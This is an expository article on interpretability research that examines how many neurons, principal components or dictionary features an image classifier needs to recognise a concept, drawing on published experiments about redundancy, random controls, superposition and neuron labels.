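Random sets work partly because the neurons' activations overlap so much. Once a random set contained more than about a fifth of the neurons in the ResNet50's layer, it did roughly as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

However, the experiment has no curve for ranked neurons. It shows that 205 random neurons can be enough, but far fewer might be enough if they were chosen by a good ranking. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that all neurons in these layers are equally useful.

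Some classes also lost much more accuracy than others. With a random 5% of the ResNet50's neurons (about 102), accuracy on trucks in CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 82%, while accuracy on cats fell from 80% to 50%. To reach 90% of its full accuracy on each class, the network needs about 205 random neurons for trucks and about 614 for cats. The ResNet50 trained to resist deliberate changes needs 154 for trucks and 410 for cats. Nanda and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, a statistic from research on incomes, and found that it rose as they dropped neurons in every network and task they compared.

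### Where the redundancy stops

An earlier study qualifies these results. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random set of neurons in the last hidden layer and zeroed the rest, without retraining. The networks still classified nearly all their training images correctly with about 50 of 512 neurons on odd versus even digits, 100 of 512 on CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100. Linear regression could also reconstruct the rest of the layer almost perfectly from a set of this size, which the researchers call a "clone", and the remaining errors looked like independent noise.

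Clones did not appear in networks trained without weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) or when training stopped before the network had fitted all its training pictures. They also did not appear in ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, even one with a last hidden layer of 8,192 neurons, where a random half of the neurons could not reconstruct the rest.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in a ResNet50 with a quarter as many neurons, because a layer can be highly redundant for telling ten classes apart without being redundant for 1,000. A clone has to preserve nearly everything relevant to 1,000 classes, without any retraining of the network. Their test allows a new classifier and a loss of a tenth of the accuracy, and mostly uses tasks with far fewer classes.

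The number of training pictures matters too. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy*, trained classifiers to distinguish five types of aircraft from a single picture of each. They ranked a ResNet50's 2,048 neurons by usefulness. The linear classifier did best with around the top 110 and got worse as they added more. The top 1% did about as well as the whole layer. These results are a best case, because the ranking used statistics from the full collection, which someone with only five pictures would not have.

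They explain the decline with an example of two neurons, one reliable and one noisy. With one training picture per class, a classifier that uses only the reliable neuron is right 90.8% of the time. One that uses both is right only 75.9% of the time, because it gives the noisy neuron too much weight. With 500 pictures per class, using both neurons gives 97.4% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the reliable neuron alone. In the real network, dropping neurons stopped helping linear classifiers once there were a few dozen pictures per class. A wide gap between the top-*k* and random curves may therefore mean only that the classifier had too few pictures to learn which neurons to ignore.

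Zhang and colleagues also ranked the neurons for every pair of aircraft types. More than 85% of the neurons were among the ten most useful for at least one pair. So a neuron can be especially useful for one comparison but not for most others, which fits the findings that a single concept requires few neurons and that large random sets perform well.

How much of its output a text model needs also depends on the task. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two models that turn texts into lists of numbers classified the texts almost as well with eight of the numbers, 0.2% of the total, as with all of them. Similar cuts reduced performance more in searches for matching texts.

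### Counting disjoint sufficient sets

As with the neurons for recognising machine-written text, a network can often still identify a concept after losing a sufficient set of neurons, if other neurons carry the same information. In the second layer of the first table, where 20 neurons have *D* = 1 and 492 have *D* = 0.3, the top 11 alone reach 95% accuracy, but the remaining 501 are more than 99.9% accurate without them. In the third layer, where the other 492 carry no information, removing the top 11 lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 93.3%.

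To measure the redundancy, a researcher can remove the first sufficient set, rank the remaining neurons again and look for another sufficient set among them. Repeating this until the leftover neurons can't reach the threshold gives a count of disjoint sufficient sets. The new ranking matters because some neurons looked useless only while their copies were available.

In the second layer, this procedure finds five sufficient sets. The first has 11 neurons, and the second has 30, made up of the nine remaining strong neurons and 21 weak ones. The other three have 121 weak neurons each, and the 108 left over are too few to form another set. The third layer has only one sufficient set. The sizes are worth reporting along with the number of sets, because five sets of 11 neurons would be a very different result. The procedure gives a lower bound on the number of sets, since dividing the neurons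 differently might produce more.

Dividing the width of a layer by the size of one of Doimo and colleagues' clones gives a rough estimate of the number of disjoint sets in a real network. The result is about ten for odd and even digits, and about five each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These sets consist of randomly chosen neurons and have to work for all the classes at once, so ranked sets for a single class would probably be smaller and more numerous.

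VGG-16 seems to be at the other extreme. In Bau and colleagues' removal test, it could hardly identify a class without the top 20 neurons, so the unchanged network probably has no second set of neurons sufficient to identify a typical class. Refitting the classifier might still reveal one among the other 492 neurons.

Classes in the same network can differ in redundancy. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, switched off a random half of the neurons in one layer at a time and averaged the results over 100 draws. In a network for handwritten digits, this damaged recognition of 7 the most and of 3 the least. Two of their possible explanations are that the network stores 3 more redundantly and that 3 takes fewer neurons to represent. Random ablation alone cannot separate these explanations, but counting disjoint sets for each digit could help.

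### Other training runs and shuffled labels

When researchers retrain a network from different random starting weights, neuron 150 in one run usually has no particular relation to neuron 150 in the next. They should therefore repeat the ranking in each run and compare the counts, without expecting the same neurons to appear.

What is sufficient for one network can be nearly useless to another of the same design, as an experiment on pixels shows. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture that best supported a ResNet18's answer. That network was right 94.8% of the time from those pixels alone, but a second ResNet18, trained separately on the same pictures, was right only 25.8% of the time.

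In a separate test, the researcher shuffles the "cat" and "not cat" labels among the pictures, then repeats the ranking, fitting and scoring. No neuron can predict the shuffled labels on new pictures, so any accuracy above chance comes from the procedure.

The effect can be large if researchers rank and test neurons on the same pictures. Suppose there are 512 uncorrelated neurons and 100 pictures, with 50 labelled "cat" at random and the other 50 labelled "not cat". By luck, the 20 neurons with the largest differences in mean activation will each have an apparent *D* of about 0.49. Adding up their activations, with the signs reversed where necessary, gives an apparent accuracy of about 86%, but the accuracy on new pictures is 50%. The random-*k* control would not reveal this error, because its neurons are not selected using the labels.

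### Random words as attributes

The same question arises for named attributes. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected a large pool of descriptions by asking the language model GPT-3 for visual features of 200 bird species. They then scored how well each description matched each picture using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as comparable lists of numbers. They used a linear classifier to predict the species from these scores alone.

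Their method searched the pool for a small set of attributes that worked well together. With 32 attributes, far fewer than the number of species, it identified 60.3% of the birds, compared with 48.6% for 16 attributes and 31.7% for eight. An earlier method, LaBo, needed 200 attributes to reach 60.9%.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with random phrases of one to five English words. The classifier was as accurate with 512 random phrases as with 512 descriptions from GPT-3. Its accuracy fell slightly with 256 phrases and sharply with 64. Good performance with hundreds of attributes is therefore no evidence that their meanings matter.

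The explanation is mostly linear algebra. CLIP described each picture by 512 numbers, and the score for a phrase is a weighted sum of them (after a rescaling). If 512 phrases give 512 independent sums, a linear classifier can undo the mixing and recover everything in the original numbers. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version for *k* random mixtures of *d* activations. A linear classifier on the mixtures can imitate any linear classifier on the activations, with an expected squared error of at most

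E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) |w|² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

where |*w*|² is the sum of the squared weights of the original classifier, and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 64 mixtures of 512 activations, the bound is still 87.5% of its starting value. It limits the error in the score, not the number of wrong answers, and it assumes enough data to find the best weights.

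In Nanda and colleagues' ResNet50s, classifiers trained on *k* random neurons clearly outperformed classifiers trained on *k* random mixtures of the whole layer, even though a random set of neurons is a more restricted choice.

### Limiting the concepts per prediction

This problem affects concept bottleneck models, which score a picture for a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores alone. If random concepts work just as well, the names don't explain the classification. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare such models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the last layer. Wong and colleagues measured the same quantity when they found 20 neurons per class for ImageNet.

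The table gives accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5. LF-CBM is an older method, and VLG-CBM is their own.

| Task and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

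The limit usually separates real concepts from random ones. In the last row, however, random concepts beat LF-CBM by more than 15 points, probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to distinguish the species, so any five mixtures of its activations carry a lot of information about them. The random control is therefore necessary even when the count is low.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, object that NEC also limits the total number of concepts a model can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the limit is 15, which may be too few for a varied class. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is based on a separate count for each picture. For each class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count the fewest products that make up a chosen share of the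 total, usually 95%. If the products are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the top two make up 90% and the top three 96%, so the count is 3. NCC is the average of these counts over pictures and classes.

With random words as its concepts, the original version of VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network even at an NCC of about 1.5, so that limit was not enough to detect random words. VLG-CBM had labelled each concept only on pictures of the classes assigned to it, which made learning a concept nearly the same as learning a class. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept on all the pictures, accuracy dropped substantially. In their own model, real concepts beat random words at an NCC of 3 to 5 but had no advantage at 10 or more. They acknowledge that random words still do much better than chance under these limits.

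*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes another defence: splitting the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own concepts. If there are *m* decisions, making them all solvable with random concepts takes about *m* times as many concepts as in a single layer.

### Background cues

A small set of neurons can outperform every random set without responding to the concept. In the earlier example of cats on sofas, suppose sofas appear in 80% of the pictures with cats and 10% of the others. A perfect sofa detector has a balanced accuracy of 85% for cats. It would rank high, far outperform a random neuron and pass the test with shuffled labels, because the link between cats and sofas is real in those pictures.

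Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed in the picture when they already suspected cancer. In their own experiments, they found cues that people could not recognise. New networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 95% of each picture's pixels masked lost little accuracy, as did networks trained on ImageNet with 90% masked. The sufficient pixels in ImageNet were often at the borders of the picture. On CIFAR-10, the same number of random pixels worked much less well. Part of that difference may come from how the pixels were selected. They were chosen to support an already trained network's answer, and their positions may reveal that answer.

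The simplest test for neurons is to separate the concept from its usual surroundings. Researchers can collect equal numbers of pictures showing cats with sofas, cats without sofas, sofas without cats, and neither. The sofa detector scores 50% on these pictures, while a set of neurons that responds to cats should keep most of its accuracy. Researchers should report the score for each group separately, because an average may hide a failure on cats without sofas, such as cats outdoors.

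That test requires someone to already suspect sofas. A more general test is to cover the cat and leave the background visible. If the top-*k* set still detects a cat, it is responding to something else in the picture. The reverse test is to paste the same cat onto many backgrounds and check whether the set still detects it. Both tests produce unnatural pictures. In the first, the shape of the patch can itself indicate a cat, so the same patch should also cover part of the pictures without cats.

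## Deciding whether single neurons are the right unit

The counts so far are of neurons. A layer with *d* neurons represents each picture as a point in a space with *d* axes, one per neuron. The number of coordinates needed to identify a concept depends on the choice of axes. Identifying cats may take 20 neurons, but only one coordinate with different axes, if one of them points from the other pictures towards the cats.

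### One direction spread over sixteen neurons

Suppose pictures of cats differ from other pictures along one direction *v*, and 16 neurons contribute to it equally. A direction has length 1, so the entries for these neurons are all 1/4, since 16 × (1/4)² = 1. A picture's coordinate along *v* is

y(x) = (a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + a₁₆(x)) / 4

Suppose the average cat picture lies 4 units further along *v* than the average of the other pictures, and every neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in *y* also has a standard deviation of 1, so *y* has a discriminability of 4 and identifies cats with a balanced accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7%. The averages differ by a quarter as much in each neuron, so *D* = 1, and *k* neurons together have a discriminability of √*k*.

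| Available | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 neuron | 69% |
| 4 neurons | 84% |
| 11 neurons | 95% |
| 16 neurons | 97.7% |
| The single coordinate *y* | 97.7% |

At a 95% threshold, the required count is 11 neurons, or 1 axis in any basis (set of axes) that includes the direction *v*. If *v* were spread over 64 neurons, the neuron count would rise to 44 and the axis count would stay at 1.

Without the noise, a single neuron would be enough to separate the two groups perfectly, no matter how many others could do the same. A high count therefore requires both that the direction is spread across many neurons and that each neuron's activation also depends on other things, such as noise or other concepts.

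A researcher can also easily get a count of 1 by choosing the axes to suit the concept. If a linear classifier can identify cats, its weights define a direction, and one coordinate along that direction identifies cats as well as the whole classifier does. By this standard, every class has a count of 1 in the last hidden layer, because the network's own score for the class is a single weighted sum. A count of coordinates is only informative if the researcher fixes the axes without looking at the concept and uses the same ones for every concept.

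Neurons satisfy this condition, but so would axes in random directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) compares the two in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. Randomly rotating the layer's 256 axes reduced the number of distinct concepts they detected by 80%. So the neurons in this layer are more interpretable than typical directions, probably because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Setting negative values to zero moves the point (1, −1) to (1, 0), but if the axes were rotated so that one pointed toward (1, −1), neither of the point's new coordinates would be negative and the same operation would leave it in place.

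This is good evidence against replacing neurons with random directions, but it doesn't rule out that directions fitted to the activations would work better.

### Superposition and neurons with several meanings

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study.

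One possible explanation is superposition, which strictly means that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A layer of *d* neurons can have at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the concepts must overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several concepts. If a layer of 16 neurons represented 16 concepts by directions at right angles, each spread over all 16 neurons, every neuron would respond to every concept, but there would be no superposition.

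Two neurons can represent three concepts in superposition. For example, cats might produce the activations (1, 0), boats (0, 1), cars (0.7, 0.7), and anything else (0, 0). Neuron 1 is polysemantic, since it responds to both cats and cars. A cut-off of 0.85 on that neuron still separates cats from everything else, so the required count for cats is 1. Cars need both neurons. Their activation on each neuron lies between those of cats and boats, so no single cut-off separates them, but the sum a₁ + a₂ is 1.4 for cars and at most 1 for everything else.

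This arrangement fails when a picture shows both a cat and a boat. If their activations add up to (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the classifier reports a car. Concepts can share neurons in this way only if they rarely appear together. A count made on crops that each show one object may therefore be too low for photographs of crowded scenes.

### Principal components of AlexNet

Principal components offer one way to find better axes. They are the successive directions of greatest variation, each at right angles to those before it. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared these axes with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. They took one set of activations from each ImageNet picture and ranked both the components and the neurons by variance.

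In the first fully connected layer, the top 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, while the same share took the top 2,782 of 4,096 neurons. Dey and colleagues then ablated components or neurons cumulatively, starting with the highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, ablating components lowered accuracy more than ablating neurons did.

They also asked 22 people to compare pairs of visualisations, each a row of image patches for a component or a neuron. In each pair, one row ran from low values to high and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the one with a coherent progression. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

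The comparison of 42 with 2,782 is weaker evidence about required counts than it seems. Principal components always capture at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because the method chooses them to capture as much as possible. Adding up variance neuron by neuron also raises the count when neurons resemble one another. If a layer consisted of 16 identical neurons, one component would account for all the variance, but reaching 80% would take 13 neurons, although any one of them would be enough to predict the other 15. The large number for AlexNet therefore shows that its neurons are strongly correlated, which is also why small random sets of neurons often work so well.

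A component's variance is a poor guide to how well it identifies a particular concept. In the earlier example with brightness, two neurons have activation *c* + *n* and a third has activation *n*, where *c* marks cats and *n* is brightness. The first principal component holds 96% of the variance, but it mostly follows brightness, and no cut-off on it identifies cats with a balanced accuracy above 62.5%. The second component holds under 4% of the variance but identifies every cat, so ranking by variance puts the two in the wrong order. To count the components needed to identify cats, a researcher would have to rank them by how well they identify cats, which Dey and colleagues did not set out to do.

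### Directions from a learned dictionary

A layer has only as many principal components as it has neurons, and they are all at right angles, so concepts in superposition can't each have their own axis. Dictionary learning drops both restrictions. It looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that adding a few of them together reproduces the layer's activations for any picture.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people understand such directions better than neurons. They chose 80 neurons in a ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and fitted a dictionary of ten directions to the whole layer's activations on them. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest on those pictures. Each participant then saw nine pictures that strongly activated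 a neuron or a direction, along with nine contrasting pictures. The participant had to say which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

In the first experiment on the ResNet50, participants were right 83.5% of the time for dictionary directions and 78.8% for neurons. Some of those trials were too easy because participants could rely on the kind of object shown. If all the contrasting pictures showed monkeys, for example, they only had to avoid the monkey. When Colin and colleagues matched the kinds of object in the two groups, the gap widened, with 85.1% for directions and 76.2% for neurons. In VGG16, the scores were 81.5% and 77.1%. The dictionary's advantage grew with depth in both networks.

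They also measured how widely each direction was spread over neurons. For a direction *v* in a layer of *p* neurons, the score is

alignment = (√p − Σ|vᵢ| / √(Σvᵢ²)) / (√p − 1)

It is 1 if the direction coincides with a single neuron and 0 if all *p* neurons contribute equally. The average was 0.40 for the ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. If a direction is spread equally over *m* neurons, the fraction in the formula is √*m*. In a layer of 512 neurons, the 16-neuron direction from the start of this section would therefore score 0.86. A score of 0.45 corresponds to an equal spread over about 166 neurons, and 0.40 to about 195.

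The real averages cover layers of many widths, and real directions have unequal entries, so the conversion is only illustrative. Some of the spread may also be background activity common to all pictures, since the method doesn't subtract the average first. Still, these directions are far from single neurons, even though they come from the same VGG16 design in which Bau and colleagues found that 20 neurons were nearly enough for a typical scene class. The two results are compatible because a direction may have small entries for hundreds of neurons while a few large entries account for most of its ability to tell one class from another.

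### Sparse autoencoders

The most common dictionary method today is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a longer list of features *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and x̂, plus a penalty on the size of *z* that keeps most features at zero. In the two-neuron example, an encoder could compute

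z_cat = max(0, a₁ − a₂ − 0.5)

z_boat = max(0, a₂ − a₁ − 0.5)

z_car = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1.2)

Exactly one feature is active for each concept. The decoder can rebuild the activations perfectly, for example by turning z_car = 0.2 into 0.2 × (3.5, 3.5) = (0.7, 0.7). One feature now represents cars, which previously required two neurons.

Trained autoencoders don't always separate concepts into single features. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a ConvNeXt classifier that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage has 768 channels, which Sharma's autoencoder expanded to 8,192 features that reproduced 99.8% of the variance. Some features matched recognisable parts, such as the struts between the wings of biplanes, but others still mixed concepts. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and secondarily to engines,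 and only on the Boeing 737. Sharma also found that the information behind a prediction was often spread over several features, so counting features instead of neurons doesn't guarantee a count of 1.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures by passing the output of an image encoder into a language model. For a pair of ImageNet classes, they averaged the language model's activations on pictures of each class and subtracted the second class's average from the first's. Adding the resulting direction to the activations for a picture of the second class made the model describe the first. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", for instance, the model described a picnic.

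They then approximated these directions with as few features as possible from an autoencoder that has about 32,000. Approximations with only 20 features steered the model about as well as the original directions. Closely matching the directions took more features, but fewer than 100. Neurons worked less well than autoencoder features for approximating the directions.

A count of 20 features for steering is not a required count, because it measures how many features are enough to change a description from one class to another, not how many are enough to recognise a class. A single feature might identify pizza reliably and still be too weak to make the model describe one. The features also belong to a language model's internal activations. (ESSI's 95% rule does select features by how well they identify an object, but in an image generator.)

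The size of the dictionary also affects the count. With enough features, an autoencoder could have one for every concept on the researcher's list, and every count would be 1. One rough correction is to compare how much information it takes to specify the chosen set. Picking 20 features out of 32,768 takes about 239 bits, roughly the same as picking 28 neurons out of 4,096. The larger dictionary therefore gives features a modest advantage, but 20 features would still take less information to specify than 100 neurons.

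Rajaram and colleagues also had people inspect individual features and neurons. The features were slightly more interpretable, but both scored highly, and the team concluded that neurons are a good basis for image information, unlike in language models. The study therefore offers evidence for using features, which describe a class direction more compactly, and for using neurons, which are more interpretable than superposition might suggest.

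### The case for neurons in 2026

The strongest recent defence of single neurons as the right unit in an image classifier comes from Cammarata, who helped first describe the circuit that became the standard example of superposition. In that circuit, a car detector in InceptionV1 appeared to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons. The researchers concluded that the network was storing "car" across those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake, because no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

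If so, a refitted classifier could learn to detect cars from the dog neurons, but the unchanged network could not. Running both tests on the same set of neurons would directly check the claim, and would also be useful for other supposed cases of superposition.

Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of the original InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture, because the improved version, with the same size and training data, is much easier to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In Cammarata's account, most of the remaining neurons with several meanings acquired them by extending an earlier meaning to related cases. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

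This evidence depends on judgements about what counts as one meaning, and the image results come from variants of a single design. We can't infer from them how legible the neurons in AlexNet or VGG-16 are, and most of the published counts come from those two networks. But the results suggest that the best unit may differ between an old network and a newer one, even when both recognise the same classes.

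The other main arguments come from language models. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active in two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the fourth Gospel. In both, the neuron was adding the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

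The same test would be simple in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, where a neuron's contribution to each class score is its activation times a fixed weight. If a neuron responds to cats and cars but has a large weight only for "tabby", its response to cars is mostly a source of error. If it also has a large weight for a car class, the classifier uses it for both. Without such a test, we can't assume that Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% applies to image classifiers, because a language model has many more neurons and a very different output.

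Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons a language model needs at a time. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the groups of neurons that the model had selected for each piece of text, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai points out that these figures come from a single model. The neurons that remain also change from one piece of text to the next. The equivalent in an image classifier would be to keep only the most active neurons for each picture. If each cat picture needed 20 neurons but different pictures needed different ones, a fixed set for "cat" would have to be much larger than 20.

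Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely resembles the description. Using closely related passages instead of random text would make it harder.

Arora and colleagues found sets of about 100 neurons that controlled a language model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They scored fixed sets of neurons on a task, which is the kind of evidence needed to estimate how many neurons a concept requires. Most earlier work at that level of detail had used learned dictionaries because researchers believed neurons were uninterpretable. However, Haider and colleagues report that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept in language models consistently respond to other concepts,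 although usually at different levels of activation.

None of these studies counts both neurons and dictionary features for the same image class at the same accuracy threshold. Until one does, the choice of unit should depend on what the count is for. Someone who plans to ablate or prune parts of a classifier needs to count neurons, because those are the parts the network has. Dictionary features may well be better for giving the shortest description of what distinguishes cats in a layer, provided that the report includes the dictionary's size and how well it reproduces the activations.

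### Whether a counted neuron has a name

Even if neurons are the right unit, a top-*k* set explains little if we don't know what its neurons respond to. Concept induction is a method for finding out, in which a program searches a large knowledge base for a description that fits pictures that strongly activate a neuron but not pictures that don't. The researcher then tests the description on new pictures.

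*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (March 2026) applied this to 64 neurons and confirmed labels for 32 of them by the 80% rule described earlier. For 29, the difference in activation between matching pictures and others was also statistically significant.

A neuron can pass both tests and still be a poor detector, because statistical significance is a weak requirement here. With 200 pictures in each group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is enough to be significant at the usual 5% level, but a neuron with *D* = 0.2 would identify the concept with a balanced accuracy of only 54%.

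The main weakness of such labels is false alarms. An error analysis from 2024 had already found that labelled neurons also fire on many images that don't show the labelled concept. The "snowy mountain" neuron is active for about half of the pictures without snowy mountains. If one picture in a hundred shows a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the pictures that activate this neuron do. The label is right about what the neuron responds to, but an activation doesn't establish that the picture contains a snowy mountain.

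A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms but would miss more snowy mountains. Combining neurons can work better. The top four neurons for "ski resort" in VGG-16 respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. None of these identifies a ski resort by itself, and the combination makes sense to a person. But the names alone would make almost any such list look convincing, so anyone who publishes the names of a top-*k* set should also give the percentage of the time each neuron is active on pictures that match its name, and the same percentage for pictures that don't.
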